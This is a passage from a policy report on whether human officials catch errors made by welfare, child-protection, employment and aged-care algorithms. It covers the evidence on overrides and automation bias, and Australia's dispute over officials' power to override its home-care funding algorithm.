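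Children whose teams could see a score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. By itself, this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not the way they combined them. They found no significant change in new reports or removals, though the trial was too small to detect even fairly large effects on removals.

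The improvement seems to have come from better choices among families with similar scores, not from following the scores. The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the scores, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see them. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited after the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Teams that had seen a score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some work piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what was new.

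Staff may sometimes have made better decisions with the score. Teams without it investigated Black children with below-average risk far more often than other children with similar risk, but this gap largely disappeared when teams had the score. Only 170 Black children took part, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The county could not legally test letting the software decide alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Staff with access to the scores did slightly better than this rule, even under assumptions that favoured the software, but the difference could be due to chance.

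*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines what staff said when a similar score appeared, using transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The meetings covered 207 reports, and the county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score. A high score changed the decision in only two cases, where the team had decided against an investigation but reconsidered after seeing a 16 or a 20. Overall, the researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions.

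Caseworkers welcomed scores that supported their view, and the researchers never saw them question such a score. They found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. When a score contradicted them, they usually explained why the software must have missed something. In one case they declined to investigate despite a score of 19, because child protection had already looked into the concerns behind it.

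Officials often had information that the software lacked. They had the new report, could judge whether its author was reliable, and knew about custody arrangements and whether a family was already receiving help. But some misunderstood the tool and expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the software did not use those records. Some admitted that they had not read the training material.

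The meetings show how staff dismissed scores, but the study did not follow what happened to the children, so we cannot tell whether staff were right. Staff also knew that the researchers were filming them, and the tool was new. Still, the habit of accepting any score that agrees with a first impression is worrying, because if a caseworker and the software make the same mistake, such a discussion is unlikely to reveal it.

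A higher score did not make an investigation more likely in either Colorado county. But the Douglas teams reached an initial decision before looking at the score, while the teams in the trial saw it before their main discussion. This may explain why the score seems to have changed what the trial teams discussed but mostly served as a final check in Douglas. No experiment has compared the two procedures directly.

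### Overrides that made matters worse

An official who overrides a tool may be correcting an error or introducing one. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer 2025), a study from Uppsala University, examined 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service in 2022. The agency's software used 26 variables to predict whether a jobseeker would find work within six months. It recommended either searching alone or joining a support programme, such as coaching or training. The caseworker saw the recommendation but not the underlying score, met the jobseeker remotely, and made the decision.

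Jobseekers booked a time without knowing which caseworker they would get, so in effect they were assigned one at random. Rambjer could compare caseworkers who often overrode the software with those who rarely did, with little risk that one group had harder cases.

The software was not very good. By the agency's own figures, it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and it depended heavily on data about a jobseeker's postcode. Caseworkers departed from its recommendation in 13.5% of decisions on average, but this generally did not help. Only 20% of caseworkers were better than the software at identifying people who would find work by themselves. A caseworker who overrode the software at the average rate reduced a jobseeker's chance of full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with one who never overrode it. The effect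 was smaller and not statistically significant after 12 months.

Most of the overrides added people to programmes, but caseworkers overrode 54% of recommendations for a programme and only 9% of recommendations to search alone. The 54% may be too high, because Rambjer generally counted people as searching alone if they had not started a programme within three months, and some of them may just have been waiting to start one.

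Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation for coaching and let a jobseeker search alone. The table compares how these jobseekers fared with a benchmark of 55.6%, the estimated share of all jobseekers who would find full-time work within six months if everyone searched alone.

| Reason for letting the person search alone | Jobseekers | Employment compared with benchmark |
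|---|---|---|
| Already working, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Likely to find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already receiving help from a job transition organisation | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| On the board of a company | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

Caseworkers did best when they knew a specific fact that the software lacked, such as the start date of a new job. Their general impressions of someone's prospects were also better than chance. But jobseekers who declined coaching were much less likely to find work, so many of them probably did need help. Still, not all of these overrides were failed predictions. A company board member was ineligible for the programme, and a caseworker who accepted a refusal may have been respecting the jobseeker's wishes.

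Caseworkers also narrowed the gap in programme access between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The software recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of Swedish-born jobseekers, a larger gap than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers placed 15.3% and 12.7% in programmes. The change came mainly from adding Swedish-born jobseekers, and the overrides lowered their employment, at least in the short term. Whether that counts as correcting the software depends on how much the agency values equal access compared with employment.

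### From hotlines to benefit offices

Staff were best at catching errors when they had reliable information that the software had not used and time to consider it before deciding. Access to a file is not enough if the file contains the same mistake as the software. Allegheny's screeners could compare a wrong score with correct records and a fresh account from the caller. Michigan's investigators often had only the quarterly wage data that had produced the flag. The Swedish caseworkers spoke with every jobseeker, but this helped most when they learned a definite fact.

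In one respect, benefits officials should find errors easier to catch than child welfare screeners do. They usually have to establish a fact about the past, such as what a person earned in a particular week, and can check it against a payslip. Screeners have to predict whether a child will be safe for the next two years, which they can't confirm from any document. Assessments of disability or job prospects are closer to the screeners' task, because they also call for a prediction or a judgement.

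Other differences in the work make benefits errors harder to catch. Hotline staff must consider every report, scored or not, so they see families the software ranks as low-risk as well as high-risk. Officials who check for benefit fraud may see only the people a tool has already marked as suspicious. They may also face far more cases than they can examine. Spending half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly letters, about as long as an Allegheny screener spends on a call, would have required some 270 full-time staff.

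The Allegheny results also offer benefit claimants limited reassurance, because screeners often compensated for scores that were too low but made little allowance for scores that were too high. A score that is too low may leave a child in danger. For someone on benefits, a score that is too high is the more dangerous mistake, because it can make an honest claimant a fraud suspect. UWV's investigations and the Australian compliance decisions suggest that benefits officials can dismiss false alarms when they look into a case or speak to the person, but neither agency's figures show how many false alarms its officials accepted.

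## Why do officials approve outputs that are wrong?

An official may approve a false alarm because they trust the software, because they can't see the error, or because they see it but find it easier to agree. The case file rarely shows which reason applied. Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies rest on an unexamined assumption about what people can do. Researchers have begun to test that assumption in experiments, though few involve welfare officials.

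### How many errors get through

Consider again the invented agency that pays 100,000 recipients. Its tool wrongly flags 4,900 eligible people and correctly flags 1,800 ineligible ones. If officials review every flag before any payment stops, the number of people who wrongly lose their benefit depends on the catch rate:

remaining wrongful exclusions = wrong flags × (1 − catch rate)

| Catch rate | Wrong flags corrected | Eligible people still excluded |
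|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,410 | 490 |
| 50% | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| 10% | 490 | 4,410 |

An agency that doesn't know its catch rate can calculate an upper limit by dividing the rate at which officials override the tool by the share of flags that are wrong. If officials override fewer than 5% of all 6,700 flags, they override fewer than 335. Even if all of those overrides are correct, they catch less than 7% of the 4,900 wrong flags, and more than 4,565 eligible people lose their benefit.

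If the tool had a precision of 97%, only 201 of the 6,700 flags would be wrong, and 335 overrides would be enough to correct them all. A low override rate is therefore reassuring only when the agency knows, from a source other than its reviewers' decisions, that precision is high. If the agency counts every upheld flag as correct, an override rate below 5% will give an apparent precision above 95%, even though only 27% of this tool's flags are correct.

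A high override rate proves little either. An official who tossed a coin for each flag, without opening a file, would clear about 2,450 of the eligible people, a catch rate of 50%. They would also clear about 900 people who were not entitled to the money.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six state and county systems, using how often reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether oversight is only nominal. Oversight is nominal when an official formally decides but lacks the information, time, authority or incentive to overrule the tool.

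### Trust in the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without properly weighing other evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it can lead people to overlook a problem because the computer raised no alarm, or to act on an alarm that other evidence contradicts. An official who stops a payment even though a payslip in the file disproves the flag may be showing this bias.

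Software that applies legal rules may invite this kind of trust. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch city where caseworkers use a program called Avola to assess eligibility for welfare. Legal experts check that Avola's rules match the law, but the researchers imagine a case in which the population register is out of date, so the program applies the right rule to the wrong facts. A caseworker who thinks the program simply implements the law may not look for such an error. The researchers did not observe this, but something similar happened in Telangana, where software applied the correct rule on car ownership to another man's car.

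Approving a wrong output doesn't prove automation bias, because the official might have accepted the same advice from a colleague. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc designed experiments in the Netherlands to distinguish automation bias from a general tendency to follow advice. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiment produced no evidence of automation bias. They could still have relied too much on advice from either source.

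A second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. The researchers varied the ethnic background of the teacher whom the advice marked as a poor performer. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether it came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. Even a tool that was equally accurate for every group could therefore lead to unequal decisions, because people would check its output more sceptically for some groups than for others.

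Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because civil servants may always have behaved differently from the earlier participants, or the earlier effect may be less reliable than it looked.

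An agency could look for selective adherence by comparing the share of wrong flags that officials catch in each group. If a minority receives a quarter of the wrong flags, officials could catch 50% overall while catching 60% for the majority and only 20% for the minority.

A Polish case suggests how stereotypes and a wrong output can together lead staff to refuse care. Since 2013 Polish clinics have used a system called e-WUŚ to check patients' health insurance. Bad data caused thousands of errors, so the government let patients listed as uninsured see a doctor if they signed a statement and brought proof of insurance within two weeks. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes a Romani migrant whose ill daughter was still refused care in 2018 after an e-WUŚ error. It attributes the refusal to the staff's hostility to Roma as well as to the software. One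 incident can't show that the same staff would have treated another family, but the signed statement procedure allowed them to treat patients despite such errors.

### Following biased advice and rejecting good advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether people would correct a biased recommendation. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to repay someone who had lent them money. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both.

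Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 477 saw grades from a generic model, 474 saw grades from a fair one and 460 decided without grades. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers warned people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had done well at the task or repaid more of the loan.

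Despite the warning, participants were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, but those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender preference but not the nationality bias. In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

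The same participants also ignored much useful advice. Even when the model clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more often than by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but those with a model earned no more than those without one. Researchers call this opposite error "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to use a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

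People can reject much of the advice they receive and still be influenced by its bias. If the recommendations change only a few close decisions in every hundred, always in the same direction, one group will do worse overall.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. Their statistics only partly support this. Participants' stated preferences did affect their choices, but by about the same amount with either model or with no model, so the models apparently neither increased nor reduced that effect. The task was also very different from a benefits decision, in which the law sets the conditions and an official can ask for evidence.

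A welfare official who dismisses a correct flag causes an inclusion error, while one who rejects a correct finding that someone qualifies causes a wrongful exclusion. Officials sometimes reject advice because they are pursuing another goal. The Swedish employment software that Rambjer studied ranks jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment, but a caseworker may prefer to give a programme place to someone who would benefit more from it.

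### What officials see, and when they see it

Some officials approve a wrong output because they have nothing to check it against. The Dutch childcare reviewers, for example, did not know why the model had picked a claim. *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector* (Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits) describes a related difficulty in Denmark, where caseworkers must be able to explain their decisions but increasingly rely on software that prioritises the output over the reasoning. One test is to ask an official to justify an approved decision without mentioning the model's flag; if they can't, their review probably added little.

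Giving officials an explanation may not stop them from approving wrong outputs. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, written by researchers for The Parliament Magazine, describes their experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could also see what each grade was based on. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right and asked for guidance on when to override.

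Benefits officials face the same lack of feedback. If an eligible person gives up after losing a payment, the official who approved the flag may never hear of the case again. To the official, the wrong decision then looks the same as a correct one.

The order in which an official sees the file and the tool's output may matter too. An official who sees the output first may read the file looking for evidence that supports it, while one who reads the file first already has a view to compare with the output. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested this in a simulation of welfare eligibility decisions. Four open-source language models acted as the reviewers and made 16,070 decisions over 12 runs. Each reviewer averaged about 134 decisions per simulated day, a rate that would leave a person less than four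 minutes for each.

In some runs, the reviewers formed a provisional assessment before seeing the algorithm's recommendation, and in others they saw the recommendation first. Seeing it first reduced the share of errors they corrected in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the model. When the recommendation came first, greater accuracy by the algorithm in routine cases also made the reviewers rely on it more in unusual ones. This is worrying because officials can come to trust a tool that is right about simple claims but wrong about people with irregular earnings or missing documents.

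All the reviewers were language models, so these figures do not measure human behaviour, as the paper warns. People may be more or less easily swayed than the models by what they see first. The results are a reason to run the same test with officials.

The closest evidence from people comes from child protection teams in Douglas County, who made an initial decision before seeing the score and rarely changed it afterwards. Deciding first may therefore protect officials from bad advice, but it may also make them too quick to dismiss good advice.

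### When agreeing is easier

Officials can approve an output without believing it. In an official evaluation of Poland's profiling software for unemployed people, 44% of job-centre staff said it was useless for their everyday work. Yet GISWatch reports that many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision maker, while others adjusted the profile to suit the person in front of them. The staff who found the tool useless may not have been those who deferred to it, but automation bias is a poor explanation for anyone who did both. A simpler explanation, from the Berlin internet and society research institute HIIG, is that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

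Approving an output usually takes less work than overriding it. In Telangana, for instance, officials had to supply reasons and evidence to go against the software. In the Dutch city that uses Avola, a legal adviser from a civil society organisation suggested that caseworkers might avoid disagreeing because they were short of time and would have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff. De Troya and colleagues, who report this suggestion, worked with eight people from the city, ombudsman offices and civil society organisations, none of whom was a caseworker.

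A duty to give reasons doesn't always discourage overrides. Swedish caseworkers often overrode programme recommendations, although they sometimes had to record a reason. The effect may depend on how much justification the agency demands. Recording that someone is about to start a job takes a moment, whereas proving that a poor widow's husband never owned a particular car can take weeks.

Officials also take a personal risk when they override a fraud flag, because they can be blamed if the claimant did commit fraud. If they approve a wrong flag, they can say that they followed the system, and the claimant may never complain. A cautious official could therefore approve a flag they privately think is wrong. An agency might detect this by using an anonymous staff survey to ask how often officials disagree with the tool and comparing the answers with the recorded overrides.

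Heavy workloads make officials more likely to approve wrong outputs when agreeing is the quickest way to close a case. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can increase people's reliance on decision support. If officials approve flags faster than anyone could read the files, or override fewer of them as the backlog grows, lack of time is a likely cause.

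But busy officials may ignore a tool if using it takes extra time. *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken* (2014), a Swedish study of an earlier assessment tool at the public employment service, found that many caseworkers saw little use in it and complained of too little time and unclear instructions. Less experienced caseworkers used it more. Local managers thought the tool influenced decisions more than caseworkers said it did, so managers' accounts of how staff use a tool may be unreliable.

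Savings targets can make wrong approvals look like good work. Suppose the invented agency counts £1,000 as saved each time it stops a payment. If its officials uphold all 6,700 flags, it reports savings of £6.7 million, including £4.9 million withheld from people entitled to it. If they correct every wrong flag, it reports only £1.8 million.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* suggests two ways to recognise this kind of pressure. One is to check whether an agency presents its success as money saved and violations detected, or as people reached and harm prevented. The other is to ask who pays for false positives. If recipients do, through a suspended benefit or a debt, the agency has little financial reason to look for mistakes.

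The evidence that such pressure changes individual decisions is more limited than the evidence about biased advice. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They worked in companies, but a benefits official whose managers want savings could face the same conflict. Robodebt's savings plan limited what officials could check, whether or not they had personal targets.

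### Who takes the blame?

An official who approves a wrong output appears responsible for it, even if they had little chance of noticing the error. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

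One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the newspapers' account left out the control room's poor design and the managers who had let a known fault continue.

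Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* that if a person reviews the outputs of a government's AI system, people presume that humans remain responsible for them. Yet the reviewer often comes at the end of a process that others have shaped.

Many of the welfare officials had little control. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the software cancelled payments without giving officials a chance to consider whether cancellation was right, and Robodebt's compliance officers had no power to make income averaging lawful.

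Frontline officials who took the blame are harder to find. The Robodebt inquiries concentrated on ministers and senior officials, and the Ombudsman held two agencies responsible for the unlawful cancellations. Frontline staff under Robodebt did absorb a lot of callers' distress, which is a real burden but different from being blamed.

The Dutch scandal fits Elish's idea somewhat better. The government blamed the large debts on officials' strict reading of the law, which shifts some responsibility from the model to the officials. This is partly unfair to them, because the courts had upheld that reading. But officials could have sent the legally required reminders that were missing from most of the sampled files, and Elish's idea applies only to blame for things outside a person's control.

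More often, governments blamed the people claiming benefits rather than the officials. Jharkhand's government called cancelled ration cards fake, Haryana's pointed out that beneficiaries had supplied the information in its database, and Michigan's penalised people for fraud they had not committed.

In these large scandals, journalists, courts or inquiries eventually looked beyond the individual decision, but a single wrong refusal may never get that attention. De Troya and colleagues report that in the city that uses Avola, a complaint goes to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible. If the city handles each complaint separately, a fault in the software can look like a series of mistakes by different caseworkers.

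Holding officials responsible could also make them more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that social accountability, meaning that people expect to answer to others for their decisions, reduces automation bias. But the prospect of blame can't help officials catch an error they have no means of finding. The city would also need to know how often Avola is wrong to judge whether its caseworkers were catching enough errors. In the city's assessment of the program's effect on fundamental rights, the answer to a question about how it measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached".

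## When is it right to stop officials from changing the result?

Officials often approve a tool's mistakes, and some of their overrides make matters worse. A government could respond by banning overrides, as Australia did in November 2025 for most decisions about home care for older people. An assessor still interviews each person, but an algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool sets the funding level, and the assessor is not allowed to change it.

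### Consistency and judgement

The main argument for stopping officials from changing the result is that people with the same needs should get the same help, whichever official they meet. If officials have discretion, the outcome can depend on whether the assessor is strict or lenient, or whether the applicant has a relative who argues well. A formula gives the same result to everyone with the same answers. When the budget is limited, a ban also protects people who never complain, because generosity to one applicant leaves less for the others.

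Discretion also leaves room for prejudice and bribery. Dutch officials once gave some girls smaller student grants than boys, and Telangana defended its software as a remedy for corruption. An official who can't change a result has less to offer in return for a bribe, although a dishonest one could still falsify the answers used to produce it.

A formula is also easier to audit. An agency that finds a mistake in the formula can rerun past cases and identify the people affected, which it can't do with thousands of private judgements. Discretion doesn't reliably improve decisions either. Most of the caseworkers in Rambjer's Swedish study judged jobseekers' prospects no better than the software did.

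But whoever writes a rule has to decide in advance which circumstances matter, and will miss some. Suppose an 84-year-old man can't cook or wash himself, his wife does both for him, and the assessment form records that someone is meeting his needs. His wife will soon have an operation and be unable to help for months, but the form has no field for that, so the assessor puts it in the notes. The answers on the form are all true, but they give a misleading picture of his situation because they leave out the operation.

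Consistent awards can still be inaccurate. Suppose ten people each need care costing A$30,000 a year. Lenient assessors award five of them A$36,000, and strict assessors award the other five A$24,000. An algorithm would award all ten A$26,000. Its awards are consistent, and its average error is smaller (A$4,000 instead of A$6,000). But the number of people with too little rises from five to ten, and their total shortfall rises from A$30,000 to A$40,000. A government therefore can't justify a formula just by showing that its officials disagreed with one another.

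### From the interview to the funding level

The Australian algorithm decides how much people receive under Support at Home, a programme that began on 1 November 2025 together with a new Aged Care Act. The country's auditor describes a heavily used system in Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days. An assessment has five steps:

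1. **Interview.** A trained assessor visits or telephones the older person. This can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs. About 24% of assessments take place by telephone.
2. **Data entry.** The assessor fills in fixed fields, using one or more of 11 standard clinical tests where they are relevant, for example to measure mobility or memory. The assessor can also write notes in free-text fields.
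3. **Algorithm.** The software considers what the person can do, how well their current help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar ones. It does not use the free-text notes.
4. **Classification.** The result is a funding level or a finding that the person does not qualify for ongoing home support. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for receiving help.
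5. **Approval.** An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, approves the classification.

The delegate must follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. The department says these criteria do not allow an ongoing classification that differs from the algorithm's result. The department makes no exception for First Nations people, though it tells assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

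Assessors can still use the software's override function to recommend residential care or short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care at home. But the department told them not to use it to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4, and said it would monitor how often they used it. The department planned to send these instructions on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that earlier guidance had promised assessors an override.

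At a Senate hearing in the first half of 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports the answer of Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department. She said that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the data accurately represents the person. She said the delegate provides a "check and balance" by making sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly.

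These checks are useful because a delegate may notice a missing answer or a test that contradicts the rest of the file. But they cover only the inputs, not the amount of care. The assessor who met the invented couple could truthfully confirm every answer while knowing that the funding would be too low. Atkinson said that the notes help the assessor write a support plan. The plan can suggest ways to spend the money that take account of the wife's operation, but it can't increase the funding.

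The tool also differs from Robodebt, in which the software departed from the law. The Rules adopt the tool's algorithmic criteria, so a person may receive too little care even when everyone has applied the law correctly. This doesn't count as wrongful exclusion, because the person has received everything the Rules allow.

### How good is the evidence for the algorithm?

Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the hearing that assessors' discretion under the previous programme had given people with similar needs very different outcomes. About 20–25% of approved home care packages were at the highest of four levels in 2024–25, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. He said that some people also received more than they needed, and that A$4 billion in unspent funds had built up.

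A gap that large is hard to explain by differences in need alone, but it doesn't measure inconsistency directly, because the people assessed in one place may have been frailer than those in another. Unspent money is even weaker evidence, because some recipients may have been unable to find a care worker to hire. The department could have tested the claim more directly by giving the same case files to several assessors and comparing their answers.

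The same test would be worth running on the new tool, because assessors still decide what to enter. One assessor may record that a woman can dress herself, while another records that she needs help because dressing takes her half an hour. An assessor who interviews her by telephone may also miss something that would be obvious on a home visit.

The department says it built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry judged whether the data could support a classification system that would at first run alongside funding decisions without determining them. It called such a trial period prudent and considered it important to its opinion that a human might still make the final decision. It did not examine whether the system would work well enough to remove the human from that decision.

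Taylor Fry also found that very few people took the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were. An algorithm based on these incomplete data might underestimate what people with dementia need. The department later adjusted the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which may have corrected the problem.

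According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support each person needed, and experts can disagree. The article also reports that no study has examined how well the integrated assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. The tool may therefore reproduce the experts' estimates consistently without anyone knowing whether those estimates were right.

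### What the review figures mean

People who disagree with their classification have 28 days to ask the department for a review. At the Senate hearing, Pugh said the department had registered about 800 requests since November and finalised 181. Of those 181, 24 (13%) had led to a different decision.

Liao reports that the number of requests had since risen to 989, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606. It upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. That leaves 65 finalised requests unexplained. The department changed the decision in 22% of all finalised cases, and in 59% of those where it either upheld or changed the decision.

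None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate. As with Telangana's re-verified ration cards, the people who ask for a review may not be typical of everyone affected. The first 181 reviews may have been the simplest. The figures also don't show whether a changed decision gave the person more care, or what had been wrong with the original.

Reviewers may also fail to count the most important errors. If they have to apply the same Rules, they can correct a wrong answer on the form, but they must uphold a result that follows from accurate answers, even if it is clinically absurd. Delegates' disagreements would be useful evidence, but the department could not tell the hearing how often delegates had challenged an outcome.

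### Pressure for an override in 2026

The dispute reached Parliament in February, when the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Rae said in March that the tool was "doing a good job". The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April.

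In June the government announced its first change, a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool's results had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently they needed help. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) then reported that the government had quietly launched a rapid review of the algorithm.

Since 29 June, delegates have been able to return a finished assessment to the assessor, who can correct or add information. The algorithm then calculates a new result, and the delegate can see both versions. Previously, the software locked an assessment once the assessor finalised it, although delegates could request a correction within 42 days of a decision. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the new function "a potential workaround" in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment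 editing*.

The government also added an escalation pathway for complex cases where the funding doesn't seem to match the person's needs. According to Liao, assessors could change what they entered, but the algorithm still determined the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the pathway as sensible and asked for clearer rights of appeal.

A bill from Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, would go further by letting qualified assessors change a result that they judged clinically wrong. It would also require decision letters to explain how the department had used the tool, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. According to the Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate passed the bill but the government was blocking it in the lower house.

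The Ombudsman reported on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) says he found the department's administration of the system unreasonable and called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had argued in an internal email that it was not a black box because outside experts could examine it, but acknowledged in the same email that the Rules did not include the equations for compounding factors. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, though the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce results.

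The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its escalation process. The Ombudsman had not tested whether the results were clinically correct, so his report supports an override but doesn't show how often delegates would need one.

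In late November a parliamentary committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). At the start of December assessors and delegates still could not do so. The government planned to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

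### Four powers that officials might have

The two sides in this dispute mean different powers by "human oversight". An official may be able to correct the inputs, change the result, refer the case to someone more senior, or suspend the tool, and each of these powers fixes different errors.

| Power | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the inputs | A wrong or missing answer | A bad result from accurate answers |
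| Change the result | A case that the formula doesn't fit | The same fault in other people's cases |
| Refer the case upwards | A difficult case, if the senior official can change the result | Harm to the person during the wait |
| Suspend the tool | A fault that affects many people | A single unusual case |

In June, Australian assessors gained more power to correct recorded answers. This would help a woman whose assessor forgot to record that she uses a walking frame, but not the 84-year-old man, whose answers are already correct. An assessor who wanted to help him might be tempted to exaggerate his disabilities until the algorithm produced a higher level, much as some Polish job-centre staff adjusted people's profiles. That would covertly override the result and put false data into the records that the department uses to improve the algorithm.

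If the assessor could change the result, the man could get more help straight away. But another assessor might refuse the same request, which is the inconsistency the government wanted to end. Referring difficult cases to a small senior team could reduce this problem, since the same few people would see them all and could notice a pattern. The value of the route planned for January will depend on whether the team can depart from the formula and how quickly it can do so.

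Cases of motor neurone disease show the limits of all three powers. The tool kept underestimating their urgency, so correcting them one at a time would have left each new patient dependent on an alert assessor. The government instead created a separate pathway for the whole group. It could also have suspended the tool for that group while officials investigated. The department's guidance does not give frontline staff the power to do this, and there are good reasons not to let one assessor switch off a national system. But someone who receives their warnings needs that power, along with another way to assess people in the meantime.

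A ban on overrides is easiest to defend when a benefit depends on a few facts that a form can record, such as a child's age. Home care depends on many circumstances that affect one another. Before banning overrides there, a government should have evidence that the formula awards the right amount of care, and somebody should still be able to depart from the formula when it doesn't fit a person's circumstances. On the available evidence, Australia met neither condition when its ban began.

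The Ombudsman's proposed power may give officials too much discretion. Almost any frail person would benefit from more care, so a "best interests" test could bring back much of the old variation between assessors. A narrower rule would allow an override only when the official records a specific fact that the form leaves out. For the 84-year-old man, that fact would be the date of his wife's operation. The Swedish caseworkers' overrides worked best when the caseworkers had this kind of information.

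## What does the law require of the human in the decision?

The European Union and the United Kingdom distinguish between decisions a machine makes alone and decisions a person makes with its help. Agencies have good reason to want their tools in the second group, because they then avoid the restrictions on automated decisions and some of the duties to explain them. In Australia, an official approves every home care result but can't change the funding level. If European data protection law applied there, a court might well treat the result as a decision the machine made alone, which would give the older person extra rights.

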